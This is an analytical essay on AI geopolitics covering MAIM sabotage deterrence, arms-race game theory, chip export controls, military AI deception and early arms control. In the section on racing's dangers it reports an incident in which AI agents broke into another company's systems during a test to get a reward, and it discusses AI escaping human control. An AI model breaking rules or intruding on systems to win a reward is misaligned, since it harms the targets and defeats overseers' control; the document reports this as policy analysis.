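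The rival would first spy on the project, then covertly sabotage it to slow it down, probably through computer networks. If that failed, the rival could attack openly, and in the worst case fire missiles at data centres or the power stations that supply them. The early steps would show how seriously the rival took the matter and leave time to negotiate before the later ones.

Hendrycks and colleagues think some of this would happen whether or not anyone planned for it, so they propose measures to make it less dangerous:

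- Governments would explain their scale of responses in advance, so that nobody mistook a cyberattack on a data centre for the opening of a general war.
- Companies would build data centres far from cities, where a strike would kill fewer people.
- States would let rivals see enough to tell a bid for superintelligence from an ordinary consumer service.
- Later, inspectors would visit data centres, perhaps with AI tools to help them.

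MAIM works differently from mutual assured destruction, despite the similar name. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas under MAIM a state sabotages a rival's AI project before it can succeed, which is closer to deterrence by denial. Hendrycks and Khoja also have a more modest aim than the nuclear strategists did. They want to hold off a destabilising project for some years, until states can agree on limits they can verify.

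### Three premises

Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), set out the argument in a form that is easier to test. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, casts the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur, and reduces the case to three premises:

1. China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States develops superintelligence and no other country has anything similar.
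2. If China expects this, it will attack American AI projects to prevent it.
3. If China attacks, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war.

The two conclusions are a prediction that the United States will not develop superintelligence alone and a recommendation that it and its rival advance slowly together while each remains able to sabotage the other. A reader can accept the prediction and still reject the recommendation.

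Delaney puts the chance that China will come to fear losing "nearly all its power" at about 70 percent, meaning that the Communist Party falls or China ceases to be a great power. China's spies will probably follow American progress closely, but foreseeing how a new system will change the balance of power is harder than knowing that a laboratory has built it. Many influential people in China doubt that today's language models lead to superintelligence. If progress is too sudden, China will miss it, and if it is too gradual, the United States may never get far enough ahead to frighten China. Wildeford is also sceptical in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, he and Delaney doubt that either country could gain a decisive lead when their AI is probably only months apart.

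Delaney puts about 60 percent probability on the claim that a frightened China would attack, because states go to great lengths to survive and an American promise of restraint would not be binding once the United States was too strong to resist. But China would have to expect retaliation, and it could instead copy or steal the leading systems and stay close behind. Karl Mueller, in his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, adds that Beijing might be content to let the Americans develop AGI first, believing that China would put the technology to better use. Beijing might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI that belonged to a private company.

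He also puts the probability that the United States would back down at 60 percent. American voters don't care much about achieving dominance, and most would care a great deal about avoiding nuclear war. But a president might think yielding would look weak, or might suspect a bluff, since China has issued many "final warnings" without acting on them. China could make it easier for the United States to stop by holding back its own programme at the same time.

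Together these figures give 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 25 percent. They are one analyst's judgements, and the product is sensitive to them. It would be 39 percent if each were ten points higher and 15 percent if each were ten points lower. Delaney is also estimating a weaker claim than the prediction itself, because he counts the attacks as a success if they delay American AI by six months, and a country that has lost six months may still arrive first.

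### Seeing a breakthrough in time

A state can sabotage a dangerous project only if it knows the project exists. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that MAIM's supporters make detection sound too easy. Satellites and spies can track chips, data centres and computing power, but progress also comes from better algorithms. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model it had built with much less money and equipment than its American competitors used. The release surprised senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations.

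Misjudging a rival's progress could be disastrous. American analysts might see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud-computing service, mistake it for an attempt to build superintelligence and recommend an attack. They might also miss a new design that needed no unusual construction until it was too late to respond. Arnold thinks the difficulty grows with the number of laboratories to watch, at least a dozen in the United States alone, and with the speed of progress. A government that suspects a breakthrough may think waiting for better information is riskier than attacking. If the other side knows this, it has a reason to attack first.

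Spying also causes trouble because an agent who can report on a project's progress can often steal the work too, so the target can't tell whether the agent is there to monitor or to steal.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that their transparency measures would help. They also say that most projections put the time from self-directed AI research to superintelligence at months or years, which is long enough to react. Their reply is fair about the race itself but less convincing about the effect of the threat, because a state that expects sabotage has one more reason to hide its progress or lie about it, as Arnold points out. MAIM therefore depends heavily on inspections that can detect more than large collections of chips, which are the easiest part of AI for outsiders to monitor.

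### Where to draw the line

AI improves gradually, with no single, unmistakable event like a nuclear explosion. Delaney notes that the United States could enlarge its data centres and training runs a little at a time without ever giving China an obvious moment to intervene. Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing the line at intelligence recursion, when large numbers of AI systems design their successors without human help. David Abecassis, another critic whom they answer, thinks that stage might last only days or weeks, so a rival that waited for it would act too late. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that governments could then agree on an earlier line, if they had inspections to enforce it.

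They also argue that a threat doesn't have to be precise. American generals have suggested that the United States might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons. They haven't said exactly what would qualify, and rivals seem reluctant to test the threat. Mueller also sees an advantage in vagueness, since an opponent that knows exactly what would trigger retaliation can safely do anything just short of it.

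The comparison with cyberattacks has a weakness, though. Everyone knows that shutting down another country's power grid is a hostile act, but AI companies train larger models every year, and their managers may not realize that a foreign government has begun to see this as a threat to its survival.

Hendrycks and Khoja say that, as a last resort, early sabotage can itself show that a line has been crossed. Elsewhere they argue that sabotage deters even if the victim never learns who did it. The same attack can't easily do both, because engineers who blame a failed training run on faulty equipment won't conclude that they have gone too far. For an attack to work as a warning, the victim must realize that someone was behind it, so the saboteur has to give up some secrecy.

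### Delay and the risk of war

Even if sabotage worked, it might not deter. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND argued in March 2025 that a state which gives up its programme loses about as much as one whose programme is sabotaged, so it may as well try. Suppose a project costs 10, success is worth 100, and rivals have an 80 percent chance of stopping it. The expected gain from trying is 0.2 × 100 − 10 = 10, so the state goes ahead. The rivals would need more than a 90 percent chance of stopping the project before the expected gain turned negative. If they could only delay the project, the state would have even more reason to try.

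Hendrycks and Khoja accept that some state might press on regardless, but think MAIM would still be useful. Money spent on protecting data centres would not go into research. Threats aimed at the riskiest methods, above all recursion, might push the state towards safer ones. If it still refused to negotiate, its rivals would at least know its intentions. Delaney adds that computing power is now concentrated in relatively few places, and that moving it underground or spreading it out would take time that the other side could use to catch up. These are good reasons to expect sabotage to slow a determined state, but weaker reasons to expect the threat of sabotage to stop it.

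The most serious objection is that an attack on a data centre could start a war. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr worry that a state could misjudge a rival's progress and strike too early, and they call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Delaney notes that a data centre may serve both a country's economy and its armed forces, so a limited attack could look like the start of a larger one.

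Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the state seeking total dominance is the aggressor and that sabotage would be self-defence. They argue that the race creates the danger of war, and that a country with little AI of its own, such as Russia, might start a preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting the leader or stealing its models. A known scale of smaller responses would give such a country other options to try before war.

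Proponents of MAIM, writing in September 2025, cited American action against Iran's nuclear programme as a precedent. It shows that a state will use force to stop a rival from acquiring a technology it fears, which supports MAIM's prediction. But the United States and Iran were at war five months later, even though Iran, unlike China, had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, so the precedent gives little reassurance that such attacks would not escalate.

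Delaney considers whether to encourage MAIM by comparing three possible outcomes: a nuclear war, a long joint slowdown, or the United States racing ahead alone because China never acts. People who think superintelligence will almost certainly escape human control without a long pause may accept some risk of war to get one. Encouraging MAIM offers much less to those who think the control problem is manageable or who dread sharing the future with the Chinese Communist Party.

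### The "suicide region"

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) uses a simple model to explain why fear of catastrophe might not slow a race to superintelligence, even if the race could end in catastrophe for everyone. Fear of nuclear war, by comparison, has restrained nuclear powers.

He compares the race with a nuclear standoff, in which a state is thinking about a first strike. The strike costs I. With probability π it destroys the enemy's arsenal and wins a prize worth V, and otherwise the enemy retaliates and does damage D. A state that waits gains nothing and loses nothing, because its own ability to retaliate keeps it safe. Striking is therefore worthwhile only if πV − (1 − π)D − I is greater than zero, which means that the prize must exceed

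V* = (I + (1 − π)D)/π.

If I = 1, D = 100 and the strike has a 50 percent chance of success, V* is (1 + 50)/0.5 = 102. If the chance of success is only 10 percent, V* rises to (1 + 90)/0.1 = 910. More destructive weapons also raise V*. With D = 1,000 and a 50 percent chance of success, the prize would have to be worth more than 1,002.

In the AI race, V is the value of the finished system, I is the cost of deploying it, and π is the chance that it stays under control. If it doesn't, both countries suffer damage D, whichever of them built it. The state that deploys first can expect πV − (1 − π)D − I. The state that comes second can expect −(1 − π)D, because it shares the risk but gets none of the value. The expected damage is the same in both cases, so going first is better whenever V is greater than I/π. If I is 1 and π is 0.5, V only has to exceed 2, however large D is.

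Tan calls the range of prizes between 2 and 102 the suicide region. If the prize is worth 50, the state that deploys first can expect 25 − 50 − 1 = −26, and the state that waits can expect −50. Both would be better off if neither deployed, but each prefers a loss of 26 to a loss of 50. A worse catastrophe widens the region. If D doubles to 200, deployment has a negative expected value until the prize reaches 202, but the race still starts at 2. By this reasoning, a serious AI accident would slow the race only if it led governments to change the rewards. If each state also thinks it is more careful than its rival, greater danger makes it more eager to deploy first.

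Tan's result depends on the assumption that the winner takes all. He expects the first state with AGI to dominate the second completely, leaving it with nothing worth having. If a nuclear power could come second and keep its independence, it would have less to fear from losing. In the model, a treaty that split the prize equally would end the race, but a smaller share for the loser would have little effect. If the loser received a quarter of the prize, the race would start at 4 instead of 2, and with these numbers the loser's share would have to reach 49.5 percent to close the region.

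Tan's model also assumes that a state that holds back can't stop its rival from deploying, and this assumption matters just as much for MAIM. If the state could stop its rival through sabotage that took few resources and always worked, waiting would be worth roughly zero instead of −50, and a state would again need a prize above 102 before it deployed. That would restore the restraint that Tan finds missing, though sabotage that often failed would restore much less of it.

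The model also gives a reason not to rely on transparency alone. Tan expects monitoring to calm both sides while each can see that the other is years from success. When one side is close to finishing, monitoring could have the opposite effect, because the other may rush out an unsafe system of its own. He recommends combining monitoring with an agreement to share the benefits.

### Protecting an AI project from attack

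A state that leads in AI also has to consider that it could be a target of MAIM. Mueller groups its options into protecting its projects, threatening anyone who might attack them, and reassuring rivals so that they don't want to attack.

Protection includes guarding data centres, concealing them, making them harder to damage and keeping spare capacity elsewhere. Most of the cost comes at the start. An attacker can still look for whatever the defender has left exposed, from power lines to individual researchers. Protection also discourages only attacks that involve some expense or risk. A government may try a cyberattack that involves almost none, even when it expects to fail. Mueller also counts striking the attacker's capabilities first as a form of protection, though this risks starting the war that the defender wants to avoid.

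Threats of retaliation are most believable against large attacks, such as missile strikes on the whole American AI industry. But a threat to respond in kind may be too weak, because a state that is losing the AI race might gladly sacrifice its own laboratories to destroy better ones. Putting data centres near towns would make a threat of stronger retaliation more believable, because an attack would kill civilians and the public would demand it. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend the opposite, keeping data centres away from towns. Measures that make a threat more believable can also make the consequences worse if it fails to prevent an attack.

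To retaliate, the victim also has to know who attacked it, and a covert attack may leave that unclear. Suppose retaliation would do the attacker 400 units of damage, and there is a 25 percent chance the victim would retaliate if it knew who was responsible. The attacker's expected loss is 100 units. If the victim has only a 20 percent chance of identifying the attacker, the expected loss drops to 20. Attacks that are small enough to hide usually do less damage, which limits the problem. Blaming the wrong country could be worse than blaming no one. Delaney thinks Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American AI, since Russia can't compete in the field, and a Russian operation that the United States blamed on China could set the two leading AI powers against each other.

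Reassurance aims to improve the future a rival expects if it holds back. Mueller's example is Japan in 1941, which began a disastrous war partly because its leaders saw no acceptable future without one. China's leaders might feel the same if they expected to lose the AI race permanently. The United States could offer technology exchanges, open some of its work to inspection, or leave its data centres somewhat exposed as a sign of good faith. Leaving them exposed would be awkward to arrange because they belong to many private companies. Mueller also advises the leading state not to exaggerate what AGI could do in war, but companies looking for investors have a strong incentive to do so, and governments have limited influence over what they say.

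No state can pursue all three fully, since it can't make its projects both safe from attack and reassuringly vulnerable. Mueller therefore favours measures that help in one respect without doing much harm in another, such as spare capacity and a better ability to trace attacks. He and David Frelinger have since developed the idea in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026). They want the United States to make its AI industry resilient enough that attacking it would achieve little, an approach based on what steadied the Cold War nuclear rivalry. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, likewise prefers mutual restraint, assurance and resilience to threats of preventive war.

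This is close to the reverse of MAIM, which requires each side's projects to stay vulnerable to the other. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a secretive race behind heavy defences would cause panic. Their warning is persuasive if China believes that losing the race would end its independence, because resilience would then remove its milder options and force it to choose between submission and a much larger attack. But a resilient American industry adds little to China's fears if China expects its nuclear forces to protect it whoever wins, and it gives China good reason not to attempt sabotage.

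## Keeping a lead and blunting the rival's systems

Resilience protects a state's AI industry from sabotage, but it doesn't counter the weapons and plans that the rival's AI makes possible. To counter these, a state can try to build better AI than the rival and make its own forces hard for the rival's systems to find and hit. Both are forms of deterrence by denial.

### The case for racing

American leaders describe AI as a race the United States must win. Vice President J. D. Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 has "Winning the Race" in its title, and in September 2026 President Trump declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" China publicly emphasizes cooperation. Three days after the American plan came out, Premier Li Qiang presented a plan for global AI governance in Shanghai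 and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization.

In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) urge Washington to reject such offers. Michaela Dodge works at the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, and Michael Hochberg is a physicist who has founded four chip companies. They argue that the courts would make American companies obey a treaty, while the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies didn't. They add that China is behind in advanced models and chips, so a rule that slowed everyone would help it catch up. In their view, the best counter to a sophisticated AI is a better one. But a country that is behind may also want limits because it fears the leader, which weakens their point about China's motives.

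*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) presents the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma before arguing against it. Each country gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each country does better by racing whatever its rival does (4 instead of 3, or 2 instead of 0), so both race and end up worse off than if neither had.

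Supporters of racing also think a lead would make AI safer. Aschenbrenner argues that a country with a "healthy lead" could use part of it for extra safety work at the most dangerous stage. Researchers may also need the most advanced systems to learn how to control them.

But a lead can deter a rival only if the rival knows about it, though a secret lead might still win a war. A government can parade a missile, but if it reveals how a cyber weapon works, the rival can fix the weakness the weapon exploits. Lonergan notes that this need for secrecy makes AI capabilities especially hard to signal.

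It is also unclear whether China is racing towards superintelligence. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, see little sign of it in what China says or does in public, and they think American technology companies have promoted the idea for their own benefit. Public behaviour is, however, weak evidence about a secret programme. Dodge and Hochberg point to Anthropic's report that Chinese state hackers had used its Claude Code tool against about thirty targets in 2025, with the AI doing 80 to 90 percent of the work. About four of the intrusions succeeded. The episode shows that China will use AI aggressively, but not that it is trying to reach superintelligence first.

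### Whether a faster race would be safer

Sarah Kreps makes a less obvious argument for speed in her chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues. She thinks the greatest danger comes before AGI arrives, while everyone expects powerful AI and nobody knows how close the others are. Her argument builds on the security dilemma described by the political scientist Robert Jervis, in which one state's defensive preparations look threatening to another, which then arms itself. Her example is the early Cold War. From 1945 to 1962, Washington and Moscow's deep uncertainty about each other's intentions contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

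Kreps thinks AGI could reduce this uncertainty by helping leaders forecast how a rival would interpret a blockade or new sanctions. Governments and companies would keep their own forecasting systems but agree on common assumptions and formats, so that rivals at least worked from similar estimates of a move's consequences. She accepts that such systems could make mistakes and that leaders might trust them too much.

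Her argument requires a race that is both fast and open enough for rivals to see test results and signs of how much computing power each project uses. Kreps admits that a state that shared this information could fall behind one that didn't. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect racing to increase secrecy because competitors can copy research ideas.

A shorter period of uncertainty is safer only if the extra speed doesn't make each year much more dangerous. Suppose the risk of war is 2 percent a year. The total risk is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33 percent, over twenty years, and about 10 percent over five. But if racing raises the annual risk to 8 percent, the five-year total is about 34 percent, roughly the same as the twenty-year risk without racing.

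Kreps assumed in 2025 that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away. In the same collection, Miles Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. If Brundage is right, little of the ambiguous period remains, so efforts to shorten it can make little difference to its length.

### Slowing the rival with chip controls

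A state can also keep its lead by holding the rival back. Advanced AI needs specialised chips that depend on a handful of companies, including Nvidia in the United States, TSMC in Taiwan and ASML in the Netherlands, which makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Since October 2022, the United States has required licences to sell China the most advanced AI chips and the tools to make them.

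A country with fewer chips has to train smaller models or spend longer training large ones. It can also run fewer copies of a finished model, even one it has stolen. If one country can run a million copies and the other only a hundred thousand, the second gets a tenth as much work out of the same model.

The United States has loosened its export controls on AI chips since 2025. That May, the Commerce Department rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have extended chip limits to much of the world, two days before it was due to take effect. The government has since allowed Nvidia to ship its H200, a powerful AI chip, to China under certain conditions. In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues took the repeated loosening as a sign that even the United States isn't racing consistently.

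The remaining controls have gaps. In February 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud for allegedly misleading the server makers Dell and Supermicro about where machines with restricted Nvidia chips were going. Reuters found at least eleven Chinese organisations trying to use restricted American chips through cloud services, which don't require hardware to cross a border. Dodge and Hochberg cite both cases and want much stricter controls that also cover software and skilled workers. They disclose that an AI model wrote most of this part of their article, though they cite a press report for each case. They also cite estimates that these chokepoints have a half-life of five to ten years, and think good enforcement could extend that to ten.

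Chip controls may slow China now, but they also give it a strong reason to build its own supply chain. Brundage warns that two separate supply chains would make it harder to estimate how much computing power each side has, and would weaken the incentive to negotiate.

### How long a lead lasts

In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated that open models, which anyone can download, were four months behind closed ones. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, estimated that two Chinese models were four to seven months behind the leading models on cyber tasks.

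Neither estimate measures the overall gap between American and Chinese AI. Epoch AI compared open models with closed ones, and companies in both countries publish open models. The institute's estimate covers two models and one kind of work. Laboratories may also have stronger unreleased systems.

How much a lead of a few months matters depends on how fast AI progresses. If the length of the tasks that AI can complete doubled every four months, a system four months ahead could handle tasks twice as long. If it doubled once a year, the same lead would allow tasks only about 26 percent longer.

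Followers can stay close to the leader by training a model on the answers of a better one, a technique called distillation, or by stealing the better model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level security scale on which AI companies generally reach level two or three, while level five would stop the best-resourced state hackers. They also doubt that being one step ahead would be enough to dominate a rival, and suggest the leader might need to be fifteen steps ahead. They leave open whether AI-run research could make a small lead grow quickly.

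Even a country with a large lead in software has to turn it into weapons before it can win a war, and a rival with better factories may make up for worse AI. According to ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable*, a RAND analysis published in January 2026 found that a swarm of 950 cheap drones would beat a smaller force of better ones. The result comes from a model of combat that dates back to the First World War. The best-known model of that period, by the engineer Frederick Lanchester, calculates a force's strength as the quality of each unit multiplied by the square of the number of units. Under that formula, a hypothetical force of 300 drones would need to be about ten times as good, drone for drone, to match the 950, because (950/300)² is about 10. The formula assumes that every drone can attack every other, so a weapon that disabled hundreds at once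 would change the result.

The armed forces also have to use the software well, and a four-month lead in the laboratory gives little advantage if they take four years to adopt a new system. Lonergan cites Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay, who expect AI to help most with planning, logistics and administration but not to replace human judgement in battle.

### Making the rival's AI less useful

A state that has fallen behind in AI can still make its rival's systems less effective. To destroy a missile launcher, the rival has to detect it, recognise it, pass on its position and hit it before it moves. The defender can interfere with each step:

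- **Decoys and deception** draw fire away from real targets or hide them among false signals.
- **Dispersal** spreads forces over many small sites, so that each strike destroys less.
- **Hardened networks** use encryption and spare links to keep working after an attack. Commanders can also let junior officers act on general instructions when contact fails.
- **Drone defences** include jammers, nets, guns and interceptor drones. Drones like those at Zaporizhzhia have no radio link to jam, so defenders also need ways to confuse their sensors or shoot them down cheaply.

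The RAND analysis *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette, 2026) recommends a similar mix for the US armed forces: large numbers of weapons, deception, delegated command and resilience to cyberattack.

Suppose a defender hides 10 launchers among 90 decoys, and the attacker has 20 missiles that never miss. If the attacker can't tell launchers from decoys, it can expect to destroy 2 launchers. If its AI correctly rules out 80 percent of the decoys, 28 possible targets remain, and it can expect to destroy about 7. AI helps the attacker in this example, unless the defender also uses AI to build better decoys.

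Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, thinks the hider may gain more than the seeker. In *Military Deception*, an early version of the argument, Geist and Blumenthal (2019) described "fog of war machines", automated systems that plan and carry out deception. They explain that one AI system can generate fake radar or radio signals while another tries to spot the fakes, and each improves by competing with the other. The hider can train such a system on complete data about its own forces, while the seeker has far fewer real examples to learn from, especially if the hider mixes false signals into its normal traffic.

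Geist develops the argument in his book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*. In *More Data Is Not the Answer*, a review of the book, Lin (2025) offers two reasons why more sensors may not give a commander a clear picture. The first is that some of the data will be wrong or deliberately false. Analysts need a theory about which data to trust, and collecting more data of the same doubtful quality won't by itself give them one.

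The second reason is that computation can grow faster than the amount of data. Suppose two radars each detect 10 objects, and a computer has to work out which detections are of the same object. There are 10 × 9 × 8 × … × 1 ways to match them, or about 3.6 million. With 20 objects, there are more than two billion billion. Efficient methods can find the best match for two radars without trying every possibility, but nobody knows an efficient method that always does so for three or more sensors. The launchers may have moved by the time the computer finds the best match.

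Lin points out that this result applies to the worst cases. Many real battlefields may pose easier problems, and an approximate answer is often good enough to aim a missile if the designers made sound assumptions about the problem. Geist's argument is therefore strong against claims that AI will detect everything, but weaker against the claim that it will detect much more than before.

The Iran campaign fits either view. Iran may have been able to keep attacking US forces because it hid its weapons well, or because it had a lot of them.

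Geist and Blumenthal don't expect deception to favour defenders in general, because an attacker can use it to hide preparations for an invasion. They expect countries to become less able to judge who is stronger. That would prolong the uncertainty that Kreps wants to shorten, although it might also help nuclear forces survive a first strike. Deception can also endanger civilians. Opinio Juris' *Law of Armed Conflict Implications of AI-Induced Fog of War* (2026) examines who is legally responsible when a deceived army hits civilians by mistake.

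### The dangers of racing

Brundage argues in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that competition is already making AI companies less careful. Two years before he wrote, companies sometimes held back a finished model for many months. By 2025, outside testing usually lasted only days or weeks. More experience may explain part of the change, but companies were also releasing models with faults they could have found before release. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all stated in their safety policies that they might relax their safeguards if competitors did.

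He expects the consequences to become more serious as armed forces adopt these systems. One danger is a "flash war", the military equivalent of the 2010 stock market crash, in which automated trading drove prices down within minutes. Two automated defence systems could react to each other so quickly that a false alarm becomes a battle before anyone can intervene. He also thinks rapid progress makes preventive war more likely.

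People could also lose control of the AI itself. Rendall and colleagues cite a July 2026 incident, in which OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test, as evidence that current systems already break rules to get a reward. Racing leaves less time to fix such problems. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if AI develops twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of systems before the next replaces it. They add that even well-controlled AI could lead to disaster if a malicious government used it or if people gradually handed over too many decisions.

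Aschenbrenner's plan to spend part of a lead on safety would be hard to follow if the lead were only a few months. Rendall and colleagues add that China might attack before the United States had finished, and that Washington might not want to slow down even if it could.

Supporters of racing reply that all of these dangers would remain if the United States held back alone. A Chinese system that escaped control would threaten Americans too, and a weaker United States might be a more tempting target. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that most of the risks remain if only the rival races. To reflect the dangers, they lower each country's payoff from 2 to 1 when both race, which is still better than the 0 a country gets by holding back alone.

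Their case therefore depends on whether one country's restraint changes what the other does. With the revised payoffs, a country that races has an expected payoff of 4 − 3r, where r is the chance that its rival races too. A country that holds back has an expected payoff of 3 − 3s, where s is the chance that the rival races anyway. Holding back is better if r exceeds s by more than a third, or about 33 percentage points. If American racing raised the chance of Chinese racing from 40 to 90 percent, for instance, the United States could expect 1.3 from racing and 1.8 from restraint. If China would race almost regardless, racing would still be the better choice. The payoffs are only meant to rank the outcomes, so the one-third threshold is only illustrative.

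Brundage wants the United States and China to both accept minimum standards for safety and security, rather than have the United States stop alone. His proposal includes checks that protect each side's secrets. Dodge and Hochberg think such checks are almost impossible against a hostile government. If they are right, China could accept the standards in public and ignore them in private.

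## Agreeing on limits before the weapons exist

The minimum standards that Brundage wants would make the AI race safer without ending it. A treaty could go further and ban a weapon before either side has it. Supporters of early treaties think governments find it easiest to give up weapons they don't yet have. Critics reply that nobody knows then how useful the weapon will be or even what it will look like.

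### Why early might be easier

Before a weapon exists, rivals have reason to agree on limits because neither can be sure of winning the race to build it. Neither side has stocks to destroy, which saves money and avoids the suspicion that the other has hidden some. No armed service or factory depends on the weapon yet. Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, think states may find it easier to ban weapons that their forces don't yet rely on for defence, and they cite the ban on blinding lasers, among others. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022), the longer report behind that article, draws on a study by the legal scholar Sean Watts, who found that widely deployed weapons tend to resist control.

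AI gives governments further reasons to agree early. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) argues against waiting to pause later. Training an advanced model takes thousands of specialised chips, so governments can hope to find and stop it. Once a dangerous model exists, they would also have to control everyone who runs it, which requires more intrusive checks. Chips spread further every year, and governments that come to see AI as vital to their security may build secret data centres, which probably don't exist yet. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, made a similar argument in the magazine Persuasion in June 2026. He fears that within a few years, better algorithms and smaller, more efficient chips could make superintelligence so cheap to build that governments couldn't monitor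 it.

### A race with even odds

An example with invented numbers shows why timing might matter. Two states can either race to build a weapon or sign a treaty that forbids it. The winner of the race gains 10, the loser loses 10, and racing also takes 4 from each. If they sign, both get 0. If each is equally likely to win, a state can expect 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 10 − 4 = −4 from racing, so both prefer the treaty.

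A state that expects to win will see things differently. Let V be the amount at stake, c the cost of racing and p the state's own estimate of its chance of winning. Racing is worth

pV − (1 − p)V − c = (2p − 1)V − c,

which is greater than zero only if

p > (V + c)/(2V).

With these numbers the threshold is 14/20, so a state that puts its chance of winning above 0.7 refuses to sign.

Suppose a race also has a probability q of causing a war or an accident in which each state loses a further D. This lowers the expected value of racing by qD and raises the threshold to (V + c + qD)/(2V). A 10 percent chance of losing 30 raises it to 0.85. If the possible loss is 60 instead, the threshold reaches 1, and even a state certain of winning gains nothing by racing.

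Delay lowers the threshold, because a state can't recover money it has already spent. If each state has spent 3 of the 4, signing saves it only 1, and the threshold falls to 11/20, or 0.55. If scrapping weapons and closing factories would also cost each state 3, a state refuses to sign whenever p is above (10 + 1 − 3)/20, or 0.4. Two evenly matched states would have signed at the start, but now they race to the end.

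Uncertainty about the winner helps only if it makes both governments modest about their chances. If each thinks it has a 75 percent chance of winning, both refuse limits, although they can't both be right. A known favourite is less of an obstacle to agreement than it seems. If both states agree that one of them has an 80 percent chance of winning, the favourite can expect 2 from racing and the other can expect −10. The weaker state would therefore gain by offering the favourite any concession worth between 2 and 10, such as a treaty with unequal limits. *Recalibrating Arms Control for Emerging Technologies* (Péczeli, 2024) observes that great powers have often used arms control to lock in their advantages.

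The example also assumes that both sides keep their word. If a state believes its rival will cheat and win with probability k, and losing this way would cost the honest state 10, the treaty is worth −10k to it. A state with an even chance of winning should still sign if k is below 0.4, but one with a 60 percent chance should sign only if k is below 0.2. A state that is likely to win therefore needs better inspections than an evenly matched one does.

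### Why an early ban might fail

In a real negotiation, nobody can put a number on V. Lamberth and Scharre expect states that are unsure of a weapon's benefits to keep the option of using it. Many armed forces already call AI "game-changing", which makes them reluctant to rule out uses of it. Lamberth and Scharre think experience will make these views more realistic, but by then the forces may already depend on the systems.

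The likely winner of an AI race is also less uncertain than the argument from timing requires. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones and warns that each side's willingness to sign an agreement may depend heavily on that gap. An American president could easily believe, rightly or wrongly, that a seven-month lead gives the United States a 70 percent chance of a decisive advantage.

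Early negotiators may also ban the wrong thing. Before the First World War, European powers outlawed poison gas only in projectiles, and Germany then released it from canisters. The ban on blinding lasers is meant to avoid this problem by defining the weapon by its purpose rather than its power. A ban on AI would be much vaguer than a ban on gas, because people disagree about which software counts as AI.

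Fujimoto and Benz (2026), researchers at an American national laboratory, doubt that the time has come to agree on limits. Their paper, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, points out that private companies lead AI development, whereas governments built the first nuclear weapons, and that AI may change faster than diplomats can negotiate. Because countries are still working out what they want from military AI, Fujimoto and Benz suggest starting with confidence-building measures. Péczeli, who works at another national laboratory, would restrict the most destabilising uses of AI rather than its development. She thinks AI is mostly unsuited to formal treaties because it has so many civilian uses, inspectors can't count it and governments lack the will. Informal promises are quicker to agree and easier to adjust, although governments can drop them just as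 quickly.

These are good reasons to keep an early limit narrow and open to revision, but weaker reasons to delay it, because by the time military AI is easier to define, states will find it harder to give up.

### When arms control succeeds

Scharre and Lamberth compare attempts to control weapons, from ancient bans on poison to modern treaties on cluster munitions. They explain the results by two conditions, desirability and feasibility, and expect arms control to have the best chance of success when both are high.

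On one view, a limit is desirable when a weapon's horror outweighs its military value. Horror includes needless suffering, the inability to spare civilians, and the danger of upsetting the political order or starting a war. Military value, which this view treats as the most important factor, means effectiveness, above all the ability to do something no other weapon can. Nuclear weapons are far more horrible than chemical ones, yet most states have given up chemical weapons while the nuclear powers have kept their nuclear weapons. On this view, that is because nuclear weapons are uniquely useful politically.

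Feasibility covers the practical side:

- **Clarity.** Both sides must know exactly what the rule forbids. In wartime, complete bans have generally held better than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances.
- **Ability to comply.** A rule that troops can easily break by accident is hard to keep.
- **Verification.** Each side must be able to tell whether the other is complying, through inspections or its own intelligence.
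- **Number of states.** The fewer governments that must join, the better the chances.

Whether a limit is legally binding seems to matter much less. States have broken binding treaties, and they have kept unwritten understandings, usually because they feared retaliation in kind. Lamberth and Scharre cite the political scientist James Morrow, who studied 48 wars between 1900 and 1991 and found that violations by one side almost always led to violations by the other.

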